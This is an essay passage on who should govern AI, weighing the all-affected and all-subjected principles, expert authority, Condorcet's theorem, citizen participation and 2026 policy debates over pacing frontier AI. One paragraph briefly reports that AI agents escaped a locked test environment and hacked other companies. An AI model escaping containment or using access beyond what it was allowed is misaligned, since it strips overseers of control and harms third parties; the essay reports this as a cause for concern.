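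The example also leaves out a third option. The company could charge each user $20 and give the money to the workers. The workers would then lose nothing, and each user would still gain $10. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say stakes must be measured separately for each pair of options. Between a release with compensation and a release without it, each side has $20 million at stake, so votes weighted by dollars would tie. Any extra weight for people who stand to lose their livelihoods would break the tie in the workers' favour. Under equal voting, the users could outvote the workers and keep the $20.

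### Affecting people without commanding them

The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, under which only people whom a decision binds or coerces are owed a say. Olympe de Gouges used it during the French Revolution when she argued, in words Lagerspetz quotes, that women who could be sent to the scaffold should also be able to sit in the assembly. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, points out that people can be "subjected" to a government in two senses. It may threaten them with penalties, or it may issue commands that claim authority over them, with or without a threat.

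The principle avoids much of the difficulty of measurement. Everyone who lives under a law has to obey it, so we know who they are before the legislature decides anything, and nobody has to work out how many dollars each of them will lose. The principle also explains why votes should be equal, since the law applies to rich and poor alike. But Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, first have to work out what being subject to the law means, and Valentini notes that the principle, like its rival, may extend the vote well beyond a country's borders.

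A private AI developer can affect people enormously without commanding them to do anything. When it releases the translation system, a translator can lose her clients without anyone ordering her to stop working. Under the all-subjected principle, she has no claim to a say in the company's decision, though she does have one in the laws that allow the release, protect the company's property and set her unemployment benefit. That claim may matter a lot if she lives in the country that makes those laws. If she lives elsewhere, the laws that govern the developer don't bind her, and she has no claim on either the company or its government.

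Fung and Gray use an example from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a Texan billionaire fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Some places get milder weather and others get worse storms. His government doesn't stop him, and people abroad whose harvests depend on the result have no peaceful way to influence him. One country sends soldiers. Those people seem to have a complaint against the billionaire even though he never gave them an order.

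Still, the all-subjected principle easily explains why a baker gets no vote on whether a competitor opens across the street. Defenders of the all-affected principle need to explain why the translator is different. They can point to the size of the effect, or argue that the baker can compete with a rival while the translator can't compete with a machine that works for almost nothing. Those are differences of degree, so they support a say in proportion to stakes better than they support an equal vote. The all-subjected principle also covers some uses of AI. If a government made everyone record their health each week in an AI app and prosecuted those who refused, everyone would be subject to its decisions about that app.

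### Unaffected voters and unequal interests

Lagerspetz also objects that if being affected earns people a say, then people who aren't affected shouldn't have one. If a decision affects 1,000 people but a million unaffected people have equal votes, the million can outvote the thousand. Goodin doesn't see this as a problem, because he expects people with nothing at stake to vote at random, so their votes would cancel out.

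They would cancel only roughly. A million random votes typically split unevenly by about a thousand, so even if the affected group were united, it would lose about one time in six. And real people don't vote at random. If just 50.1% of the million leaned the other way, perhaps because of an old prejudice, they would have a majority of 2,000 and the affected group would usually lose. The best reply is to give unaffected people little or no weight, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey do, though somebody then has to decide who is unaffected.

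Lagerspetz also argues that interests can't explain why democracies give citizens equal votes. European governments once weighted votes by what people supposedly had at stake. In Swedish and Finnish local elections a voter had between 1 and 100 votes, depending on how much tax he paid. In Prussia the top two classes of taxpayers, between 13% and 20% of adult men, chose two-thirds of the electors. These systems kept the rich in charge, but Lagerspetz thinks their defenders were at least consistent, because if people should have influence in proportion to how much decisions affect them, and decisions affect big taxpayers more, then big taxpayers should have more votes.

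Brighouse and Fleurbaey can reply that these governments measured the wrong thing. A tax on bread may take more money from a rich household but leave a poor one without dinner. If anyone deserved extra votes in an unequal society, it would be the poor, although Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't recommend this. Their reply answers the charge that the principle favours the rich, but not Lagerspetz's deeper point. Before anyone can weight votes, people have to agree on what the issue is, whose interests it affects, how much it affects them and how to balance them fairly. Most political arguments are about these questions. The great advantage of one person, one vote is that people can use it before they agree on the answers.

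He explains equal votes differently. A law on military service may have no effect on a middle-aged professor, but the state makes it in the name of every citizen, and in that sense it concerns them all equally. A decision in another country may worry or delight people, but it doesn't concern them in the same way.

Another of his objections is that political institutions shape our interests, so we can't identify the interests first and design the institutions around them. For example, an illustrator's financial interest in which pictures a company uses to train its model depends partly on whether copyright law lets her charge for them. Defenders can accept this and keep most of their view, because they can start with the interests people have now and revise the list when the law changes. Some of the interests Warren cares about, such as food and shelter, would matter under any legal system.

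Lagerspetz rejects a general right to vote on whatever affects us, but he keeps a weaker right to be heard. Someone significantly affected by an organisation's decision may be entitled to information, consultation or an appeal. Valentini reaches a similar conclusion by separating who should decide from how they should decide. She thinks that being affected bears mostly on how. Job applicants are the people most affected by a hiring decision, but nobody would put them on the panel. She adds that the panel should treat applicants fairly but otherwise not weigh their interests very heavily, because its job is to pick the best candidate. How much weight an affected person's interests deserve therefore depends partly on the purpose of the decision.

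In *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, Miklosi (2012) argues that when it seems unjust that a decision affects people who had no chance to take part in it, the injustice lies entirely in inequality, not in their exclusion, as supporters of the principle believe. This fits AI rather well. A few very rich companies make choices that affect people with far less power, and perhaps we would mind less if both had equal power. If Miklosi is right, taxing or breaking up the companies might remedy the injustice without giving anyone a say in how they train their models.

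A defender of the principle could answer with a case in which everyone is equal. Two equally rich towns share a lake, and each lets its factories pollute the water. They do each other equal harm, but neither controls whether its water is safe to drink. If it is wrong that neither has a say in what the other does, inequality can't be the reason. Miklosi might say that the towns only need a treaty, but a treaty would give each town some control over the other's decisions, which is what the all-affected principle recommends.

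### Should outsiders have a vote inside an AI company?

The boundary problem applies to companies as well as countries. In a 2026 article, *The boundary problem of democratising AI in the workplace*, the political theorist William Chan considers two proposals for including outsiders. One would involve them in research and product design, and the other would put them on the bodies that oversee a company's use of AI. He concludes that being affected justifies a modest voice for them but not an equal one.

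Chan tests outsiders against four possible grounds for including them in AI companies' decisions. They meet the first, because those decisions affect them. But they lack the shared culture and interests that employees have, and managers can't give them orders. The remaining ground is that including them might improve decisions or teach the public about AI. Chan doubts that either benefit requires equal power, since companies can ask outsiders to test a product before its release without letting them decide whether to release it. He thinks campaigners who want only some input for the public are asking for something companies already provide, while those who want equality need a much stronger argument.

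However, the employees' shared interests may be a reason to trust them less. People who own stock in a company and hope its product succeeds are not obviously the right people to decide what happens to translators. Taking orders from a manager gives employees a good claim to a say over the manager, but not a claim to decide for people outside the company. In *The Boundary Problem in Workplace Democracy*, Stehr (2022) argues that corporations in general should use the all-affected principle to decide who belongs in a democratic company, even though it would include a very wide range of people, and that campaigners for workplace democracy are wrong to concentrate on workers.

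Chan believes that AI companies behave badly mainly because employees who raise ethical concerns have little power against their bosses, so he wants more democracy at work. But he concedes that a company's staff might unanimously support a harmful product, and that their votes would then make it look more legitimate. To prevent this, he wants democratic states to control the companies from outside. Citizens would then have real power over the company, through the law rather than a seat on a committee. This works for people who live in a state that can control the company, but the translator abroad would still have only her modest voice.

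### The claim follows the effect

Of the 1,000 workers who will each lose $20,000, perhaps 300 are terrified, 300 are wrongly confident that they will find something better, and 400 haven't heard of the new system. On the all-affected principle, they all have the same claim because they have the same amount at stake. A retired man in another city who lies awake over the release has no claim, because it won't affect his life. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that feeling strongly about an issue "does not suffice" for extra power.

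The 400 who know nothing are the hardest to include because they won't write letters or come to a hearing, though the retired man probably will. A company or government that waits for people to come forward will hear from those who are worried, so if it owes a say to the people it affects, it has to seek them out.

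## The case for deciding by expertise

A government that consults all 1,000 workers can learn from them how losing their jobs would affect them. But most of the workers have no way of knowing whether the new system will really take those jobs, or whether it could help someone make a weapon. Being affected by a decision doesn't make a person good at predicting its effects. When a mistake could ruin or kill people, getting the decision right can seem more important than letting everybody share in making it.

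### Following someone who knows more

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) how knowing more could give one person authority over another. Under his normal justification thesis, an authority is legitimate if people who follow its directives act better on the reasons they already have than they would by relying on their own judgement.

Suppose a lorry driver comes to an old bridge with a sign that sets a limit of 10 tonnes. He already has a good reason not to drive onto a bridge that will collapse. The engineer who set the limit knows what the bridge can bear and the driver doesn't, so the driver will act better on that reason by obeying the sign than by guessing. Raz adds that the sign should replace the driver's guess. If the driver thinks the bridge would hold 16 tonnes and averages the two figures, he will take 13 tonnes across and lose the benefit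 of the engineer's knowledge.

This kind of authority is narrow. The engineer has authority over the weight of the lorry but not over where the driver spends his holidays, and she may have none over another engineer who tested the same bridge last week. She would also lose her authority if she set the limit at 10 tonnes to send traffic past her brother's petrol station, however much she knew about bridges. Raz recognised that in some matters, deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well. A matchmaker might predict better than the woman in Nozick's example which suitor would make her happy, but the choice would still be hers.

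The thesis supports the authority of an AI regulator more easily than that of an AI company. Every developer has good reason not to build something it can't control, but each may ignore that reason for fear that a competitor will get ahead. If a competent agency told all of them to slow down, each might follow its own reasons better by obeying. A company that wanted the same authority over the public would have to show that its decisions served the public's reasons and not just its shareholders'.

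### A right to competent decisions

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the American philosopher Jason Brennan defends a competence principle meant to protect the people who have to live with a decision. He argues that it is presumptively unjust to take away people's lives, liberty or property, or to seriously damage their prospects, through decisions that an incompetent body makes or that anyone makes incompetently or in bad faith.

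Brennan compares voters to a jury. If jurors convict a man without listening to the evidence, or because they dislike people like him, he has a right to a new trial even if he is guilty. Brennan sees no reason to hold an electorate to a lower standard, since its choices can also cost people their freedom or their lives, and the people who voted the other way can't opt out. He is willing to consider epistocracy, which gives extra power to those who know more. Citizens who passed a test of basic political knowledge might get additional votes, or a council of well-informed people might have the power to veto laws but not to make them.

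Both a terrified public that knew nothing about AI and an excited board of directors would make bad juries. The clause about bad faith also applies to a developer that understands its models better than anyone but releases a dangerous one to raise its share price.

The comparison with a jury is weakest where people disagree about what a good decision would be. Jurors have a definition of murder to apply, but nobody has given voters a definition of a good future with AI. The knowledge test has a similar problem. An AI company would probably ask how developers train a model, while a translators' union would ask what happens to people who lose their clients. (A citizens' assembly, where people drawn by lottery hear evidence before they deliberate, tries to make ordinary people more competent without any such test.)

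### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing best does not by itself entitle someone to rule. He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy, and replies to would-be expert rulers, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly what her patient ought to eat, for example, but that doesn't give her the right to force him to eat it.

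Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others. But he thinks power over people needs a justification that all reasonable points of view can accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. An educated elite may also share biases that do more harm than its knowledge does good. If most people with degrees are well off, for example, giving them extra votes favors the rich. The same worry applies to AI, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that sell them.

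Brennan replies that he claims only that incompetence can disqualify people from being the boss, not that knowledge makes anyone the boss. Someone who fails a driving test may not drive, but that doesn't give the best driver authority over other drivers. This reasoning works for driving tests, but when a law takes votes away from some citizens, the others go on making decisions that bind everyone. The remaining voters thus become the bosses of the excluded citizens, who can ask what entitles those voters to rule.

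Raz's bridge example shows the difficulty too. A retired engineer standing beside the sign might know as much as the engineer who put it up. She can tell a driver that his lorry is too heavy, and he would be a fool to ignore her, but only the highway authority can fine him. Unlike her, the engineer who put up the sign has a public job, with rules about what they may order and somebody who can dismiss them.

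### How big a risk is, and whether to take it

Even perfect knowledge of a danger doesn't settle whether to accept it. Stoller (2026) reports in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, put the odds that AI kills everyone within a decade at 10%. Suppose two of his colleagues accept that figure, but one wants to stop AI development at once and the other wants to continue because a new medicine might save their dying child. They agree on the facts, so further tests of the models might not resolve their disagreement. A third person could reject both positions without knowing how to train a model.

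Could anyone be an expert on the second question? In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) consider letting specialists in ethics determine what values AI systems should follow. Reasonable people disagree about what those values should be, whether there is a single right answer, and how to find it, so the specialists can't justify their choice just by proving it correct.

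They might instead use a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, such as "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend. Suppose an official is 60% confident in a moral view on which releasing a model scores +10 and 40% confident in one on which it scores −30. The expected score is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30, or −6, so she holds the model back. If she were 80% confident in the first view, the score would be +2 and she would release it. This may be a sensible way for her to make up her own mind, but a citizen with different degrees of confidence can still ask why hers should count.

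Steingrüber and Baum also suggest that experts could avoid forcing their values on people if users had a choice of AI systems. An assistant that refuses to order meat doesn't coerce anyone who can easily switch to another assistant or walk to the butcher. This argument works for shopping but not for a risk of extinction, which people can't escape by switching systems.

In practice, technical questions and value judgements often overlap. Testers have to decide how much evidence they need before failing a model. If they require little, they will sometimes stop a harmless model, and if they require a lot, they will sometimes let a dangerous one through. Choosing between those errors means deciding which is worse, so a result that looks technical also depends on a value judgement. Experts should therefore tell everyone else which error they have chosen to risk, though they need not hand over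 the whole test.

### What the sheep farmers knew

Experts can also be wrong about the facts. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and the British government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep. Officials expected the ban to last about three weeks, but the last restrictions on British farms ended in 2012. The officials had relied on research into lowland clay soils, which bind caesium. In the acid, peaty soils of the hills, the caesium stayed mobile and grass took it up, so sheep kept eating it.

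The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and, in the 1990s, published the best-known account of the affair. The farmers did not know the soil chemistry but knew a lot about sheep. They thought an official's suggestion to feed the animals straw was absurd, because hill sheep would hardly touch it. Scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether spreading a mineral on the grass would reduce the contamination. Farmers warned that sheep used to open hills would lose condition in pens, which would spoil the results, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason.

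Many farmers also suspected the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Officials told them the caesium had the signature of Chernobyl, but the scientists later accepted that only about half of it did, and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

The farmers could contribute because they had worked with sheep for decades, not because they were worried. A frightened shopper in London would not have known how hill sheep behave in pens. But the farmers couldn't measure caesium in a lamb and depended on scientists to do it, so their example doesn't show that ordinary people know as much as scientists.

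Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff, built a theory on cases like this in a 2002 paper on what they called the third wave of science studies. They regard the Cumbrian farmers as experts without certificates and dislike the phrase "lay expertise" because it suggests that people have expertise just by being members of the public. People with contributory expertise know enough to add to the work of a field. People with interactional expertise know enough to discuss that work properly with those who do it, as a good science journalist might. In the technical part of a decision, Collins and Evans would listen only to these two groups, with or without degrees. In the political part, everyone would have an equal right to participate.

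On this view, a translator has real expertise about where an AI system mistranslates a contract, and a nurse may know that her colleagues have stopped reading an AI system's alerts. Neither can tell from that experience whether a model can deceive its testers. Wynne replied to Collins and Evans in 2003 that their division of decisions into two parts comes too late, because experts have often settled what the problem is before the technical part begins. If officials ask only how much caesium is in the meat, a farmer's point about the few weeks in which he can sell his lambs looks irrelevant. Collins and Evans can keep their two parts if the public helps choose the questions as well as judge the answers.

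### 1,001 voters

A crowd of people who each know very little can sometimes outperform an expert. The French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem about this in 1785. Suppose three people vote on a question with a right answer, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. All three are right 21.6% of the time, and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any one voter.

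The effect grows with more people. If 1,001 voters are each right 52% of the time, about 520 vote correctly on average, and 501 are enough to win. Chance typically moves the total by about 16 votes either way, so a shortfall of 20 is fairly unusual, and the majority is right about 90% of the time. If the voters are each right only 49% of the time, they average about 490 correct votes and need luck to reach 501, so the majority is right about 26% of the time. Adding more voters lowers that figure further, to about 2% with 10,001 voters.

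Steingrüber and Baum point out that experts can vote too. Eleven independent experts who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 92% of the time, slightly better than the 1,001 voters who are each right 52% of the time. We therefore can't use the theorem to choose between democracy and expertise without knowing how often the members of each group are right. The theorem also doesn't apply to questions that have no right answer, and whether a danger is worth accepting may be one of them.

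The independence assumption matters just as much. Suppose 200 of the 1,001 voters take their opinion from the same frightening news report, which has a 52% chance of being right, while the other 801 judge independently. Each voter still has a 52% chance of being right. But the independent voters will split by only about 33 votes on average, and almost never by more than 200, so the 200 almost always decide the result. The majority is therefore right about 52% of the time, no more often than a single voter.

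An exciting product launch would have the same effect as a frightening report. If 200 people all trust the same demonstration, they add only one piece of evidence between them, however enthusiastic they are. The same applies to experts. If all eleven rely on one safety test that is right 70% of the time, their majority is also right 70% of the time, and the independent crowd beats them. Following a shared source does no harm when the source is very good, so a fear that spreads after a real accident may make people more accurate. But the number of letters from frightened people does not measure how many of them have separately observed a danger.

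### Worried insiders

The people who build frontier AI seem to be both knowledgeable and worried about it. In July 2026 employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that had 1,324 signatories by the time Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. They warned of "a real risk" that AI would improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it, because the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They wrote that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down deliberately.

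Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter's signatories included senior executives. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted mechanisms ready for later and did not ask for a slower pace now. He thinks the letter proves at least that many employees are "terrified". Even if it does, we can learn no more from their terror than from whatever caused it.

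Some of the causes of concern are serious. A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Dawn Song, who signed the letter, cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software. Stephanie Chan, who also signed, wrote that after ten years in the field she was still surprised every few months by how fast it moved. Her remark is a reason to prepare for surprises, but also to doubt anyone's forecast, including her own.

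The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it seems. The signatories work for a few companies, read many of the same results and talk to one another, so they are more like the 200 people with one news report than like 1,171 independent voters. The list also doesn't show how many colleagues read the statement and disagreed. A few people describing exactly what they had seen would be more useful than another thousand signatures.

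Worry, knowledge and position are easier to separate in individual cases. An accountant at an AI company may be as frightened as its researchers and own as many shares without having seen any test results, while a researcher who has seen them all may be calm. A government that wants to know how dangerous the models are should ask the researcher. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His resignation changed his position without reducing what he knew.

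A company's position does create duties. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published that month, the writers called on AI companies to negotiate a framework for pacing their work, with outside verification. They cited the companies' "technical expertise" and "moral responsibility", and the likelihood that AI would move faster than governments. They added that such an agreement should not replace government action. A company that has poisoned a river may likewise have a duty to clean it up, and know best how, without having any right to decide how clean the river should be.

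Insiders also know more partly because their employers keep so much secret. Unlike the retired engineer, who can inspect the bridge herself, an outside scientist can't inspect a model that a company keeps on its own computers. A company that says only insiders understand the danger could change that by letting outsiders inspect the model. Outsiders therefore have a strong claim to check what insiders say.

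### Amodei's plan and Sacks's reply

Evaluators inside the companies are one part of the legislation that Amodei outlined in November 2026. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. They would assess the risks of models they use internally as well as those they sell, and government agencies or licensed testers would check the models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. The government could block a training run as well as a release. To control the pace of the whole field, Amodei prefers a qualified agency that holds back models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the combination close to a licence to train.

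No company could revoke that agency's powers, so Amodei is using his expertise to argue for an authority over companies like his, not to claim that authority himself. OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal on the same day for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but Parekh observes that they specified no government role or means of enforcement.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, he argues that testing and paperwork are fixed costs that large companies can absorb and small ones can't. If these costs came to $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but a startup with $10 million in revenue would have nothing left.

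The strength of this argument depends on whom the law covers. Sacks objects to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts that at about a hundredth of what leading models use. In October he had conceded that some ideas in a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A higher threshold would answer much of his complaint, but it might miss smaller models that become dangerous later, which VandeHei and Allen say safety advocates have long feared.

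His suspicion about motives has some support. Karpf complains that Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the testing that Anthropic already does. Stoller linked the staff's warnings to a coming share sale that would make many of them rich. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and Parekh (2026) reports that the price rose about 8% on the day of the plan and that the waiting period Anthropic has adopted for itself is only 14 days. But Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies that comply to remain liable for harm (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*), which a company that cared only about avoiding trouble would oppose.

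Sacks has gone further with Coxon, suggesting that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Even if someone did arrange it, that would not settle whether what Coxon said about the companies is true. Sacks, a venture capitalist, also has his own reasons to want light rules for startups, so disqualifying people for having an interest would disqualify both sides. It is better to treat an interest as a reason to check a person's claims. An independent economist can estimate what a rule would cost a startup, and outside scientists can repeat a company's safety tests.

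Sacks's alternative leaves more to the experts than Amodei's does. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making their products safe (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would discipline them through product liability instead of a system of approvals. The company would decide first, and a court would review the results afterwards. This suits harms that a company can pay for, but a large enough disaster may leave nobody to sue. If a firm worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, its victims can recover at most a tenth.

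### Panels that advise

The main official scientific bodies on AI avoid Estlund's question because they don't claim authority over anyone. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how well safeguards work. By design, it leaves policy recommendations to others. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt measures that prove ineffective, while governments that wait for better evidence may leave people exposed. Scientists can explain this dilemma, but deciding how long to wait requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

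The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025, and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 over the objection of the United States. The members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of governments, and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. That rule makes the panel look fairer to countries without an AI industry and makes the members a little less likely to share the same mistakes. The panel's yearly report must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so a government can ignore it without breaking any rule.

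Both panels depend heavily on published research, and companies don't publish everything they learn about their newest models. Unlike the panels, the agency in Amodei's plan would have access to this unpublished information and the power to stop a training run. Its scientists could find out whether a model would help someone make a weapon. The law creating the agency would have to settle how much of that danger the scientists may allow and who can overrule them.

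## The case for democratic control of AI, and its critics

Elected politicians would write any law that set how much danger scientists may allow, so the decision would rest indirectly with voters, most of whom couldn't run or interpret a safety test. Officials in other fields faced this problem long before AI. In 1990 Daniel Fiorino, then at the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave three reasons for letting ordinary people take part in decisions about environmental risk. Their involvement may lead to better decisions, because people without scientific training sometimes notice problems that experts miss, as the Cumbrian sheep farmers did. It may also make the public more willing to accept the result. And people may have a right to take part, whether or not their involvement improves anything.

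Suppose a health service asks 500 people whether an AI system should decide which patients see a doctor first. If a nurse among them points out that the system underrates the pain of patients who speak little English, and the designers fix it, the consultation has improved the decision. If nobody tells the designers anything new but fewer people complain afterwards, the service has gained acceptance. If their answers change nothing and the complaints continue, only a right to take part could justify asking them.

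Public acceptance is the weakest of these reasons. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* warns that without public involvement AI governance will "lack legitimacy and risk public backlash". Backlash is a real problem, but a government that only wanted to avoid it could run an effective advertising campaign instead. It would also have reason to consult only the people most likely to protest.

### An equality that people can see

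In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the American philosopher Thomas Christiano offers a basis for a right to take part. He thinks a just society advances everyone's interests equally. But people disagree about what that involves, understand their own lives better than other people's, and tend to mistake what suits them for what is fair. Anyone who decides alone will therefore favour their own point of view, even if they mean well, and everyone else will have reason to suspect this. Christiano concludes that equality has to be public, meaning that people can see that their society treats them as equals. Giving each person one vote meets this requirement, because everyone can see that their votes are equal even when they disagree about nearly everything else.

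An AI company might sincerely try to weigh everyone's interests equally, but a translator who lost her clients because of its decision would have no way to check whether it had weighed hers equally. She can check that her vote counts as much as the chief executive's.

On the democratic argument, citizens have a say in how AI is governed whether or not they are afraid of it. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll worded the question differently. If 70 out of 100 voters want a slower pace, they have a good claim to get one because they are a majority. That claim is the same whether all 70 are afraid or only 30 are and the other 40 are annoyed about their electricity bills.

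Christiano also limits what the 70 may do. A majority that takes away other people's votes or basic liberties destroys the equality that gave it authority, so it could not ban the mosque in Masley's example. His case for equal votes applies to people who live under the same laws and have roughly similar stakes in those laws as a whole, so it is strong within a country and much weaker across borders. It gives citizens equal power over the laws that AI companies must obey, but not a vote on each model a company trains.

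### What companies mean by democratising AI

AI companies often promise to "democratise" AI, but they usually mean something other than democratic control. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues distinguish four uses of the phrase in *Democratising AI*. Democratising use means making AI cheap and easy for many people to use. Democratising development means helping more people build and modify it. Democratising profits means spreading the money it earns. Only democratising governance gives more people influence over whether and how companies build AI, and who may have it.

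Democratic governance of AI can conflict with wide access to it. An AI system for discovering drugs would mainly help pharmaceutical researchers, but other people could use it to find new poisons. If the public wanted to restrict such a system, governing it democratically would mean letting fewer people use it. Seger and colleagues think democratic governance should take precedence, because wide access is good only if the people it affects would want it.

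Access is also hard to take back. Meta gave academic researchers and some others access to a language model called LLaMA, case by case, to prevent misuse. Within about a week, someone leaked it to the public. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, argued against having "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". But a company that gives its model away also makes a decision for everyone that no election can undo.

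An AI company could also share its profits without asking anyone what it should build. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would bind companies only to donate part of their profits in any year when those profits exceeded, say, 1% of the world's economic output, which is more than a trillion dollars.

### Voice, consideration and domination

If the only reason to involve the public is that it improves decisions, a company may stop involving it after finding something that improves them more. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) look for a reason that would still hold then, and find it in how people ought to relate to one another.

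The argument begins with voice, the chance to be heard. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people are more satisfied with a decision when the process seems fair, even if the decision goes against them. People who lose their unemployment benefits, for example, mind less if someone listened to them before the decision, and even a chance to speak after it helps.

An official can listen to people without considering their needs, so decision-makers must also be willing to consider those needs and must make that willingness clear. Wielinga and Buijsman call this benevolence. One reason for requiring it is self-respect, since people learn from how a judge or an official treats them whether their community thinks they matter.

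But a kind official can still have complete power over the man's income. For the last step, Wielinga and Buijsman therefore draw on the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who wrote in 1990 that people suffer domination when others can determine the conditions of their actions "without reciprocation". They think companies do this through social media feeds and search engines to millions of people, who can hardly avoid using them and have no comparable power over the companies. They also mention Dutch municipalities, where civil servants rather than elected politicians often choose the algorithms that affect citizens. They conclude that the people affected by an AI system need representatives whose views carry real weight, with particular attention to groups that already have little power.

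Their most interesting evidence comes from a 2019 study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining the algorithm's rules didn't make people see it as fairer. The researchers then let groups explore other divisions, discuss them and change the algorithm's division if they wanted. People judged this process significantly fairer, even though 80% of the groups kept the algorithm's division.

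Wielinga and Buijsman think people valued the discussion and the chance to see that no better division was available. They admit that participants may instead have approved of the process because they discovered that the algorithm's answer was the best one. A further experiment could let some groups explore the alternatives without the power to adopt them. If those groups were just as satisfied, information and discussion would explain the result, rather than power.

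The groups in the study could change the result, and a fifth of them did, so a company that staged the discussion and kept the decision for itself couldn't rely on their approval. A company that did offer people control might read the 80% as good news, since it could expect to change very little.

Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman also found that people rejected an algorithm's decision as illegitimate when it rested on arbitrary or morally bad grounds, even if the result was good. When the grounds were acceptable, people still viewed the algorithm more favorably if they liked the result. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that people may care about the grounds only because bad ones usually lead to bad results.

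All of this evidence is about what people think is fair, and someone who is cheating people can still seem fair to them. The case for democratic control therefore has to rest mainly on Young's argument, which implies that unaccountable power is wrong even when the people subject to it are happy with it.

### Does a private developer have the kind of power that needs a vote?

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, rejects the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI. He argues that broader participation meets no real need for legitimation, duplicates existing institutions, uses so many resources that it causes injustice, is "morally myopic", and is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt people to ask for it. He would rather make the agencies that carry out collective decisions more democratic.

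In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) explain Himmelreich's reasoning about legitimation. Participation takes time and money and may produce worse decisions, so it needs a justification. It is justified when power is coercive, has pervasive effects on people's lives, or involves them in a system of cooperation. Himmelreich thinks AI doesn't create any of these conditions. If a judge uses software to help decide who stays in jail, the court was coercive before it bought the software, and the public should control the court.

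A private developer seems even further from that sort of power, since it can't jail or tax anyone. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI coerces us in a broader sense, because banks, hospitals and courts have come to depend on it, so people in modern societies can't opt out. That is true, but it is also true of electricity, and "coercion" is an odd word for depending on electricity. Still, the comparison shows that people may need public control over something that never gives them orders. Most countries regulate the electricity grid by law, though few let customers vote on where to put pylons.

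Pervasive effects are a bigger problem for Himmelreich, who attributes them to the institution that uses AI. This works for hiring, because employers chose whom to hire before they had AI and are responsible if someone loses a job because they misuse a hiring tool. But no institution ranked the world's news for two billion people before the software existed. Wielinga and Buijsman answer Himmelreich that social networks and search engines could not exist at today's scale without their algorithms, so their effects can't be blamed on an older institution.

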